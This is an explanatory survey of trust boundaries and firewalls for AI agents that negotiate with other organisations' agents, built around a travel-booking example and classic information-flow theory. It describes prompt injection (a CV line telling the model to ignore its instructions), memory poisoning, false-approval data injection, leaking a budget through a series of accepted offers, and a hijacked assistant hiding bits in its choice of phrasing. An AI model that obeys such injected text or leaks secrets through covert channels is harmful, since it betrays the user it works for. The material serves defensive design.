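# Firewalls and trust boundaries between artificial agents that exchange data

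## What one agent can expose to another, and where the boundaries lie

An artificial agent is a program built around a large language model (a network trained to continue text) that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human help. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, define such a system as one that plans in a loop, calls external tools, reads and writes a lasting memory, and coordinates with other agents. Agents increasingly coordinate across organisations. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, count more than 150 organisations that have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another and receive the result without seeing the other's model, memory or tools.

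A peer agent is the agent at the other end of a connection, and it usually works for someone else. Anything the two agents exchange crosses a trust boundary, which is a point where data or requests move between parties that do not fully trust each other. An agent firewall is a component that limits what may pass, either at that boundary or between an agent and its own data.

A user might ask an assistant to plan a trip to Berlin for under €2,000. The assistant holds the user's home address, a medical record, the budget and a payment credential, and it has to deal with a travel company's agent. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) studies almost exactly this case. The assistant in the paper has a store of personal information and a set of tools, and it exchanges free-text messages with the outside agent until it has finished the task. At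 each turn it must decide what to disclose and how far to act on what it has just read, without knowing whether the outside agent is cooperative, self-interested or hostile.

An agent has to disclose some information, since it can't book a hotel without giving dates and a place. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much detail to give. An airline needs a departure city but not a street address, and a caterer needs to know about a food allergy but not the medication list. Budgets are harder to handle, because a seller needs some idea of the budget to make sensible offers, but the exact ceiling is the figure the seller would most like to have.

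### The parts of an agent's internal state

An agent's internal state is everything it holds while it works. What a peer gains depends on which part of that state it can access and whether it can read that part or write to it.

| Part | In the travel case | What a peer gains by reading | What a peer gains by writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context: the text the model is working from now | The user's request, the budget, the conversation, any record just looked up | Everything in play for this task, including limits the user would not volunteer | Influence over the next reply or action |
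| Stored memory | Address, medical record, earlier trips | Facts from unrelated tasks | Influence over later sessions |
| Credentials | The payment credential | The power to act as the user elsewhere | The power to make the assistant work through an account the peer controls |
| Activations, including the KV cache (the vectors a model keeps for text it has read) | Numbers computed from all of the above | Possibly the underlying text, and options the assistant weighed but never mentioned | A change in what the model generates, with no readable message to inspect |
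| Weights | The model itself, with any fine-tuning | A copy of the model and of whatever it memorised in training | A lasting change in behaviour on every task |

A peer seldom has or needs direct access to any of this, because it can read and write through the assistant. When the travel agent asks about special requirements, the assistant looks up the medical record, which brings the record into its context, and includes some of it in the reply. Every message the peer sends is also added to the context, and if the assistant saves a note about the conversation, the message reaches memory as well.

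Stored memory can hold several kinds of information. The CoALA framework, which *AIM* (2026) cites, separates working memory (roughly, the context) from episodic, semantic and procedural memory. For the travel assistant, the last three might hold a trip the user cancelled last spring, the user's address, and the steps for claiming a refund. According to *SMSR* (2026), software usually turns the new request into a vector, ranks the stored entries by cosine similarity (how closely their vectors point the same way), and places the top few in the model's context as facts or worked examples. The model tends to follow those examples, so an entry can act as an instruction even if it isn't phrased as one. Lotfi and Karim add that a planted memory affects every later interaction that retrieves it, whereas a planted message typically affects only one.

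### Messages, shared memory and activations

Agents ordinarily communicate by exchanging text messages. A filter can check each message before it is sent, and a person can read the log afterwards. But this takes extra computation, because the sender must generate every word and the receiver must process the text from scratch.

Agents can also share a memory store. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, describes a common pool that several principals (the people or organisations the agents act for) write to and query under different roles. The traveller's assistant could enter the dietary needs once, and the airline's and hotel's agents could each look them up. The assistant knows who will receive a message when it writes one, but with a shared store the system has to decide later what each reader may see in response to each question. Deletion is also harder. After a user asks the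 system to forget a detail, *GateMem* requires that the agent not recover it, confirm it or help anyone reconstruct it. In its tests, current memory agents fell well short of what a shared institutional setting needs. One user's entries can also shape the answers that all the others get. *SMSR* cites an attack called MINJA that exploited this in shared settings, with an injection success rate of about 98 per cent across GPT-4 and Claude agents.

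The remaining route is a latent handoff, in which one model skips text and passes its KV cache or other activations directly to another. The receiver then continues as if it had produced them itself (*KVMARK*, 2026). *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains their appeal by comparing the capacity of a token with that of a hidden state. A token, the word or word-fragment that a model emits at each step, can convey at most log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 15 to 17 bits for current models. The hidden state from which the model chose the token is a list of 4,096 numbers or more, with a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. This gap overstates the practical difference, since a message has many tokens and raw capacity is a poor guide to how much the receiver can use. Still, Liu notes that a single token leaves out the alternatives the model considered, their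 relative probabilities, and its uncertainty, which an agent may need to keep secret. For example, an assistant that asks for a better price in text doesn't reveal that it would have taken the first offer, but sharing its activations might.

Liu recommends latent communication for tightly coupled agents that share an architecture or can be aligned to one, and natural language where organisations must interoperate or people must oversee the exchange. Under this advice, the traveller and the travel company would use text, and activations would pass mostly between agents under one operator. Those agents may still serve different users, so the trust boundary remains.

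### Three aims

The traveller wants three things from the connection. Confidentiality means that the medical record and the exact budget stay private. Integrity means that the company's messages do not manipulate the assistant's judgement. Authority means that there should be a limit on what the peer can cause the assistant to do, whatever the assistant discloses or comes to accept. Practitioners rank similar risks highly. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, updated its Top 10 for language-model applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the first three entries as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

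These aims can fail separately. An assistant may keep every secret and still believe a false claim that only a non-refundable fare remains. Another may believe every claim it reads but do little harm because it can only hold a reservation for a day. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish between misleading pressure, such as invented urgency, getting the assistant to drop a constraint the user set, and getting it to use a tool outside the task. The first two are failures of integrity. The third is a failure of authority, and it often leads to a failure of confidentiality because actions such as sending an email can leak data.

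Limiting authority is the aim that depends least on the model. *AgentCap* (2026) assumes that an attacker may already choose the model's tool calls, and requires that even then the agent exercise only the authority written into a valid capability, a signed grant for particular actions. An agent that delegates can pass on only a narrower grant. *AgentCap* notes that these controls cannot make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined how agent frameworks control delegated work and found that they instead rely on the model itself to decide what it may do. In tests that treated the model as untrusted, a default runtime failed against all four delegation threats tried. Three of four popular frameworks shipped with no confinement, and the fourth shipped with only some.

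### What a network firewall can and cannot check

The word "firewall" comes from network security, where it means a device or program that controls traffic between networks with different security policies. Radack (2009), in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls*, a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, describes several generations. The oldest, packet filters, check each packet's address and similar details against a list of rules, without inspecting its contents. Stateful firewalls also track which connection a packet belongs to. Application firewalls inspect the contents and can detect a forbidden type of email attachment or a misused protocol. A proxy prevents the two sides from connecting directly. Each side connects to the proxy instead, which controls what is forwarded.

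Checking a message's address, port and format does not show what the message reveals. Suppose an assistant asks for a hotel near a lake, and on another occasion for a hotel near a dialysis clinic. Both requests go to the same address through the same port in the same valid format, but the second discloses a diagnosis. The same checks also don't show whether an incoming claim, such as "this fare ends in ten minutes", is true.

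Radack's older advice to block all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy does not expressly permit still applies to agents, but it is hard to say what "expressly permit" means for ordinary language. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose letting the task determine what is permitted. Planning a trip requires certain kinds of information at a certain level of detail, and the agent can withhold the rest. Outgoing messages use abstraction, the release of a coarser version of a fact, so a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". Incoming messages are reduced to fields such as price and star rating, with no field that could carry attempts to pressure the agent. They reject training a classifier to recognise bad messages because an attacker needs only one phrasing that the defender failed to foresee.

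### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but obeys as an instruction. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

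Databases once had a similar weakness, but parameterised queries remedy it thoroughly by fixing in advance which part is the command, so the engine can never run the user's input as one. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they have no separate channels for commands and data, only a sequence of text and a prediction of the next token. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, lowers the risk without creating that separation. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the old security problem in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges for them. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The travel assistant would then lose access to the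 medical record and the payment credential once it had read a message from the company. The rule is sound but hard to apply here, because the user wants the assistant to read the company's offer and then pay for it.

False data can mislead an agent even when it contains no planted command. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, and all that matters is whether the approval is real. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming an authority that the user had not granted and the other neutral. They then tested two widely available injection detectors, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect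 separation. A better detector would not help much, because the text doesn't show whether the approval is real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally from this that any fixed rule strict enough to refuse every false claim of approval will also refuse some true ones. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from attacks on real products, finding that false data with no instruction in it can lead an agent to actions its user never intended.

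### Five adversaries

The protections an assistant needs depend on how the other agent behaves. A curious peer follows the protocol and does not attack, but it stores what the assistant tells it and draws conclusions. For example, a travel company might infer from repeated questions about step-free access that a traveller has limited mobility. Only confidentiality is at risk, and filtering the company's messages to the assistant would not protect it.

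A malicious peer chooses its messages for their effect on the other agent, and no single message has to look unusual. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that because the peer is itself an agent, it can adapt to the replies, ask for a little more each turn, and try a new justification after a refusal.

A compromised peer is an agent that belongs to an honest company but is controlled by somebody else, perhaps through text planted in a hotel review that the agent read. This is worse than an openly hostile stranger because the agent still passes identity verification and has a good record. Forough and colleagues stress that proving which software a peer runs does not prove that what it says is true. The compromise can also spread, and Lotfi and Karim cite work on a malicious instruction that copies itself from agent to agent.

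A relay carries messages between the two ends. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) assumes that some intermediaries only observe traffic, while others intercept it, reuse access tokens or forge the details attached to a message. End-to-end encryption protects against a relay that only forwards messages, but many relays in agent systems are themselves agents that have to read a task to pass it on. Lotfi and Karim note a further weakness in Agent2Agent, where each agent knows only its immediate caller. If a booking agent passes a traveller's request to a hotel's agent, the hotel's agent cannot tell from the request who originally authorised it.

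The last role is the host, the party that operates the machine or platform on which the assistant runs. The host can read the assistant's context and credentials unencrypted, change what the tools return, and read or alter any firewall that runs as ordinary software on the same machine. Hardware enclaves, protected areas of a computer meant to keep out the machine's own operator, exist mainly to guard against this adversary. One company can fill several of these roles, for instance by selling the trip and running the platform the assistant uses.

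### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal results prove that something holds, or that no design can achieve it, for every case that fits their definitions, but a real conversation may not fit them. Cryptographic and hardware constructions give guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions. Forough and colleagues list four for enclaves: the hardware behaves as specified, the code inside is the code the user meant to trust, the standard cryptography holds, and whoever checks the evidence checks it properly.

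Controlled experiments put agents in prepared situations and usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their stated goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier laboratories took part. The competition used 41 scenarios, and another model simulated some of the tool outputs. Tests like this allow fair comparisons between models, but their rates apply only to the scenarios and attackers tested, and a more determined attacker may succeed more often.

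A demonstrated attack on a built system shows that something can happen outside the laboratory. Choi and colleagues got browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click where an attacker chose, and found ways to run an attacker's code through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. One such success refutes a claim of safety, but it does not show how often the attack occurs. Estimating that requires observing agents in use, and there is little such evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Attackers may rarely try it, or victims may rarely notice, since an assistant that tells a travel company slightly too much leaves a log that looks like an ordinary, successful booking.

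## Formal results on revealing part of a secret

Computer scientists studied controlled disclosure long before language models existed, and they defined exactly what counts as a leak. But each definition relies on assumptions about how programs behave, at least one of which is false for an agent built around a language model.

### Confinement and covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The customer can fairly easily keep the service away from other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing the data the customer had to supply to the service's owner. Such leaks usually leave no trace, unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence for a complaint. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

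The obvious escape routes he listed include storing the data until the service's owner next calls it, writing the data to a file the owner can read, and sending the owner a message. Less obviously, the owner must receive a bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill only reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the machine.

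Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because its purpose is to carry information to the owner. The changes in speed form a covert channel, because nobody intended them to carry information. He put files and similar storage in a separate class and thought the operating system could deal with them. The travel assistant's messages to the company are a legitimate channel, while its response time is a covert one. If the assistant replies more slowly whenever it has to consult a medical record, the company can infer from the delay that a record exists.

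A fully isolated program would leak nothing, but it would be of little use. Lampson instead proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into legitimate channels, such as the bill, and covert ones. The customer computes the bill from the vendor's published terms, and the vendor may decline the job. For covert channels, the operating system has to slow the program down or add pointless disk reads until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to cap the channel's capacity.

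All of this assumes that the customer trusts the operating system underneath both programs, and that somebody has listed every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The first assumption fails for a peer agent, because the travel company's agent runs on the company's machines and the traveller can't confine it. The traveller can try to confine the assistant instead, by treating it as the service that might leak. Masking is then difficult because the legitimate channel carries free text. Suppose planted text has taken over the assistant, which can open each message with any of eight equally polite phrases. Its choice of phrase can carry three bits per message, and a person reading the log would see nothing odd.

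### Labels and how they combine

Confinement treats the service as a sealed box. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, followed the data inside it. Every piece of data carries an information-flow label, which Denning called a security class, and a relation A → B states that data labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. An operator ⊕ gives the label of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes b from a₁ to aₙ, the step is secure only when

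label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a label is a set of those categories. Medical data may flow only into places whose label includes "medical", and a result computed from medical and financial data may flow only into places whose label includes both. The labels form a lattice, so any two have a lowest label above both and a highest label below both. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. A sequence of secure steps is therefore secure, and a checker can examine a program one step at a time.

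Finding all the flows is difficult. If b starts at a nonzero value, then after the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" runs, b reveals whether a was zero, even if the assignment was skipped. Denning called this an implicit flow. Agents produce implicit flows easily. For example, if an assistant answers "no dietary requirements" when there are none and declines to answer when there are some, declining reveals that there are some.

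Implicit flows can defeat a monitor that updates labels only as a program runs. Denning gave an example due to Fenton, with a secret a and two public variables, b and c, that both start as false:

- if a is false, set c to true;
- if c is false, set b to true.

When a is true, the first line does nothing, so c stays false and keeps its public label, and the second line sets b to true. When a is false, c becomes true and the monitor marks it secret, but the second line does nothing and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to a and keeps its public label. The monitor does not detect the leak because part of the information comes from an assignment that did not happen. Denning's remedy was to analyse the program beforehand and raise c's label whether or not the assignment to c runs.

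Enforcement can also leak secrets. Denning described a program that reveals a secret number x by deliberately committing x violations, which the program's owner can count in the record of blocked operations. A firewall that tells the peer each time it blocks a message can leak a secret in the same way.

Denning left covert channels out of her model, which also assumes that one can see which inputs went into each result. This assumption fails badly for language models, which compute each word from their whole context. The rule therefore gives everything a language model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Once the travel assistant has opened the medical record, even its question about breakfast times counts as medical. This label is correct as a worst case, but applying it would block the whole conversation. This is one reason to track labels outside the language model, as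 some systems built for agents do.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what an observer sees rather than by tracking data through each step. They modelled a system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence, then running the rest, leaves the second group's output unchanged. For example, if the first group creates a file, the system must still report to the second group that no such file exists.

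Most later work on programs applies the idea to data. As Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, state it, a program c satisfies noninterference if, for any two starting memories M₁ and M₂,

M₁ and M₂ agree on all public values ⟹ c's public results from M₁ and M₂ also agree.

For the traveller, this means that if one medical record is swapped for another while everything the company knows and has said stays fixed, the company must observe the same thing. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that this requirement protects secret values, whereas definitions based on events protect the fact that something took place. A traveller may care about both, since the fact that the assistant searched for clinics can reveal as much as the clinic's name.

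Useful cooperation almost always violates noninterference. An attacker learns from a failed login that one guess was wrong, and a published average salary depends on every salary in the firm. If the traveller's dates and destination are secret, a noninterfering assistant would have to request the same trip whatever its user wanted.

Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function captured everything the system gives its users. They also set aside what they called the aggregation problem, in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. Sabelfeld and Myers's version compares only runs that finish, so it ignores what an observer might learn from a program that never stops. These gaps matter more for agents, because a peer notices a missing or late reply. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the definition has to compare the probabilities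 of replies. This is manageable, and Sabelfeld and Sands extended their own framework to probabilistic programs. But the definition covers every pair of secrets and every conversation. A type checker can prove that it holds for a small program, but there is no practical proof for a model with billions of weights. Testing pairs of secrets can reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

### Delimited release

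The deliberate release of part of a secret is known as declassification. Programming languages that enforced labels often had a command for it, but Sabelfeld and Myers noted that the command came with little or no guarantee about what else might escape along with the intended release. Their remedy, delimited release, relaxes noninterference by exactly the amount agreed. Let e be the function of the secret that the owner agrees to reveal. The rule becomes

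M₁ and M₂ agree on all public values, and e(M₁) = e(M₂) ⟹ c's public results from M₁ and M₂ also agree.

Two secrets need to be indistinguishable only when the agreed function has the same value on both. Suppose the function is whether the traveller needs a step-free room. One traveller has arthritis and another has multiple sclerosis, and both need such a room. The company must not be able to tell these two apart, but it may distinguish either of them from a traveller who can manage stairs.

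The definition rules out misuse of a permitted release. Sabelfeld and Myers consider a program that may publish the average of several salaries. An attacker could overwrite every salary with the first one and then publish the average, which reveals that salary. If two employees earn 2 and 3, the true average is 2.5 and the altered program publishes 2. If they swap salaries, the true average stays the same but the program publishes 3. Delimited release rejects the program because its output changes when the permitted average does not. Sabelfeld and Myers call such attacks laundering, and their type checker prevents them by forbidding any change to a variable before its release. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that replaces a number with its parity (odd or even) and then releases the result.

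Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same idea in terms of groups of values that a peer cannot tell apart. If the peer knows nothing about the secret, all its possible values form one group. If the secret is a number, learning its parity splits that group in two, and learning the number itself puts each value in its own group. A release policy specifies how finely the peer may divide the possible values.

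Delimited release governs what a program reveals. Sabelfeld and Sands also ask who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. Who controls it matters a great deal for agents, because the peer often chooses the questions. Robust declassification, as they call it, requires that an attacker who manipulates the system should learn no more than one who only watches. *Decentralized Delimited Release* extends delimited release to data with several owners, each of whom can add a release policy while the program runs. Its monitor is conservative and stops some runs that would have been safe.

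The basic definition can't express some sensible policies, such as "reveal the budget or the flexible dates, but not both", although Sabelfeld and Myers suggest how to add such rules. It also ignores how hard a computation is. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if a policy permits the release of any one-to-one function of a secret, a program that prints the secret itself satisfies the definition, because the function's output and the secret distinguish the same possibilities. Under this definition, an assistant that may send a one-to-one code in place of a passport number may also send the passport number.

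For language-model agents, the weak point is the function e, which is supposed to be an explicit expression in the program. When a model blurs an address, the result may depend on the wording of the request and the rest of the model's context, so e is no longer a fixed function. The designer can fix this by computing e in ordinary code and giving only the result to the model that talks to the peer. If that model receives "step-free room: yes" and has no other route to the medical record, it can't reveal the diagnosis, whatever the peer asks.

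### How permitted answers add up

An answer that complies with the policy can still do harm in combination with others. The assistant can answer twenty yes-or-no questions in at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different ways. If each question splits every group of possibilities left by the earlier ones, the peer can tell that many possibilities apart.

If a budget ceiling is a whole-euro amount from €0 to €2,000, there are 2,001 possibilities. The answer to "Could you pay €1,000?" removes about half of them, and the next answer can halve what remains. Eleven honest answers are enough to find the exact ceiling, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The company's agent can get them without asking for the ceiling, by making eleven offers that the assistant accepts or rejects in principle. Twenty answers would find any amount up to €10,485.75 to the cent. Refusals don't necessarily protect the ceiling, because a refusal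 is a third possible response, and twenty questions with three possible responses each allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

Sabelfeld and Myers analyse a similar attack on an electronic wallet. The program is allowed to reveal whether the wallet holds enough for one purchase. The attacker's version repeats the comparison with different prices and recovers the balance one bit at a time. Delimited release rejects the attack because the policy covers only a single comparison with the initial price. A policy that permitted every comparison the peer requested would have allowed the attack.

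Coarse facts also combine to identify people. Take a region of 2,000,000 inhabitants and three attributes with invented frequencies: 1 person in 100 uses a wheelchair, 1 in 20 works in a school, and 1 in 100 eats no gluten. If the attributes are independent, the number of people with all three is

2,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 10.

A hotel might reasonably ask for any of these facts, and none of them is a name. One more attribute with a frequency of 1 in 10 would leave about one person. The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent. If everyone with the first attribute also had the third, the third would add nothing and 1,000 people would remain. If the attributes rarely occurred together, the three might already identify one person.

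A limit on each message therefore protects very little. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log up to four digits of a card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits are logged, four purchases reveal all sixteen. A limit on each conversation has the same weakness if the peer can start another one later, so the assistant needs to keep a record of what it has told each peer and check each new answer against the whole record.

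Such accounting is limited because the assistant doesn't know what the company has already bought from a data broker, or whether two companies share what they learn. Free text is also hard to measure. Liu puts the most that one token can convey at 15 to 17 bits, so two tokens have a raw capacity of at least 30 bits, and 21 bits are enough to single out one person among 2,000,000. Most sentences convey far less than their raw capacity, but guaranteeing a limit on disclosure requires counting all of it. Short forms with fixed options have a much lower capacity.

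### Which disclosures are appropriate

Delimited release enforces an agreed function but does not help in choosing one. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is an attempt to define which flows of information are proper. In this theory, people share information within social contexts such as medicine, employment or travel, each with its own norms. A norm specifies the type of information, who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and under what condition it is shared, such as in confidence or with that person's consent. A disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its context, however secret or public the information was beforehand.

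A traveller may tell an airline's medical desk about a heart condition, in confidence, so that the desk can confirm she is fit to fly. The airline's sales agent should not receive the same fact from her. A lattice of labels could separate the two recipients, but whether the disclosure is appropriate also depends on its purpose and on what was promised, which are awkward to express as a level of secrecy.

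Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum formalized the theory in temporal logic in 2006. Positive norms permit a flow if a condition holds, and negative norms forbid it unless a condition holds. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it breaks no negative norm. Temporal logic can refer to earlier and later events, so a norm may require that the person consented beforehand or that the recipient give notice afterwards.

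The formal version assumes that the norms are known and that each message arrives with correct roles and types attached. The first assumption is doubtful for agents because people have barely begun to form expectations about what one assistant should tell another. The second fails whenever the roles come from the conversation itself. A company's agent may claim to be the medical desk, and the assistant can't verify that from the text alone, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails with false claims of approval show. The recipient's role has to be established another way, such as through a verified identity. Even then, the assistant must notice medical information that no field in the message labels as medical, as with the hotel near a dialysis clinic.

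### The confused deputy

A peer can exploit what the assistant is allowed to do, as well as what it reveals. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of this danger. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

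Hardy argues that no check inside the compiler would have been a good fix. Users had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories, and the list of sensitive files kept growing. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some of the authority had nothing to do with files.

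Hardy's preferred alternative is the capability, a token that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to supply. Similarly, a travel company that wants the assistant to update a record must supply the capability for that record, and the assistant does not use its owner's credentials on the company's behalf. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents for this reason, and *AgentCap* is one detailed design.

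Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks, and used it to prove that capabilities don't stop all such attacks. Capabilities work against an attacker who explicitly hands the deputy a reference to something the attacker may not touch. But an attacker can also designate a target implicitly, by influencing which of the deputy's own capabilities it uses. The paper identifies restrictions under which capabilities do stop every attack, but they make the language useless for nearly all practical purposes. Tracking the provenance of each value (where it came from) needs fewer restrictions, and none if the tracking also covers influence through the program's decisions.

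Implicit influence is normal for a travel assistant. The traveller has given it a capability to spend up to €2,000 on a hotel, and the company's messages are supposed to affect which hotel it books. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such division, and it chooses a hotel using the traveller's request and the company's messages together. Full provenance tracking would mark almost every choice as influenced by the company, for the same reason that Denning's rule marks every word as medical. The capability still limits the loss to €2,000, even if the company's messages mislead the assistant.

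### Boundaries as Markov blankets

All of these theories assume that one can say where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins. AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tried to define that line in a 2022 essay, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. His subject is living systems in general, and the examples in Critch (2023) include a cell membrane, a national border and a digital firewall around a local network.

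The definition divides the state of the world into four parts. The viscera V are the inside of the system, and the environment E is everything outside it. The boundary between them has an active part A, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part P, which the environment mostly controls. For the travel assistant, V would be its context and memory, A its outgoing messages and tool calls, and P the messages and tool results it receives. If all influence between V and E passes through A and P, the boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Critch's blanket is directed, because A carries influence outward and P carries it inward.

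Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how far they fall short. He uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the amount that Y tells an observer about X when the observer already knows Z. At each time step t:

- infiltration is I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ), the influence of the environment on the system's next state and action beyond what came through its inputs;
- exfiltration is I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ), the influence of the inside on the outside beyond what went through its actions.

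An average or a maximum over time gives the total, and both totals are zero for a perfect boundary.

These measures capture routes around the boundary, much like Lampson's covert channels, rather than breaches of confidentiality. An assistant that emails the entire medical record to the travel company has an exfiltration of zero, because the record left through A, the proper channel. Prompt injection likewise adds nothing to infiltration when the text arrives as an ordinary message. A host that reads the assistant's memory directly does cause exfiltration, and one that edits the memory causes infiltration. A separate rule, such as delimited release, has to govern what passes through the boundary.

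Critch also requires that the boundary and the viscera together follow a decision rule, and that their decisions keep that rule valid as a description of the system. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary because each opens according to its own rule. A successful prompt injection counts as a violation if we describe the assistant's rule as carrying out the user's request, but not if we describe it as whatever the model's weights compute, since the hijacked assistant still follows that rule.

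Finding an agent's Markov blanket is a problem in its own right. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* presents an objection from Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a particular set of variables in a model of the world, but an agent may move, so one has to know where it will be at each moment before one can say which variables form its boundary. According to an added note, the original argument made an unnecessary assumption about how the blanket relates to a causal model. A participant in the discussion of the essay accepts the point about location but maintains that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets. The same difficulty can arise in software. An assistant may keep its memory on one company's server, run its model on another's and hand part of the task to a temporary helper, so the variables that separate it from the world can change between messages.

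## Cryptography and enclaves that let another party compute on a secret

Delimited release specifies how much a peer may learn from a secret, but someone still has to compute the answer. Suppose a traveller will pay at most €1,900 for a trip and a travel company will accept no less than €1,800. Their agents want to know whether the maximum is at least the minimum, but neither wants to reveal its figure first. A broker they both trusted could hear the two figures, answer yes or no, and forget them. Cryptographers and hardware designers have found several ways to get the answer without a broker.

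### Secure multiparty computation

In secure multiparty computation, the parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs, and each learns only the output. One building block is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts called shares. For example, if sums are reduced to their remainder after division by 11, an agent can split the number 1 into the shares 4 and 8, because 4 + 8 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. Someone who sees only the 8 learns nothing about the original number, because the missing share could make the total any number from 0 to 10.

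To keep the calculation small, suppose the price must be €1,700, €1,800, €1,900 or €2,000.

1. The buyer's agent writes a 1 for each price the traveller would pay, which gives u = (1, 1, 1, 0). The seller's agent writes a single 1 at its minimum, which gives w = (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results, written u·w, gives 1 if the maximum meets the minimum and 0 if it doesn't.
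2. A helper known as a dealer, who never sees the prices, sends the buyer's agent a random list a = (4, 9, 2, 7) and the number 9. It sends the seller's agent a random list b = (3, 5, 8, 6) and the number 7. The 9 and the 7 are shares of a·b, which is 115 and leaves 5.
3. The buyer's agent keeps a as one share of its list and sends the other, u − a = (8, 3, 10, 4). The seller's agent keeps b and sends w − b = (8, 7, 3, 5).
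4. The buyer's agent computes u·(w − b) + 9 = 18 + 9 = 27, which leaves 5. The seller's agent computes b·(u − a) + 7 = 143 + 7 = 150, which leaves 7.
5. They exchange these two numbers and add them. The total is 12, which leaves 1, so a deal is possible.

The random lists cancel, because u·(w − b) + b·(u − a) + a·b = u·w. Each agent sees only a randomly masked version of the other's list. The final exchange reveals only the answer, since either agent could work out the other's last number from the answer and its own last number.

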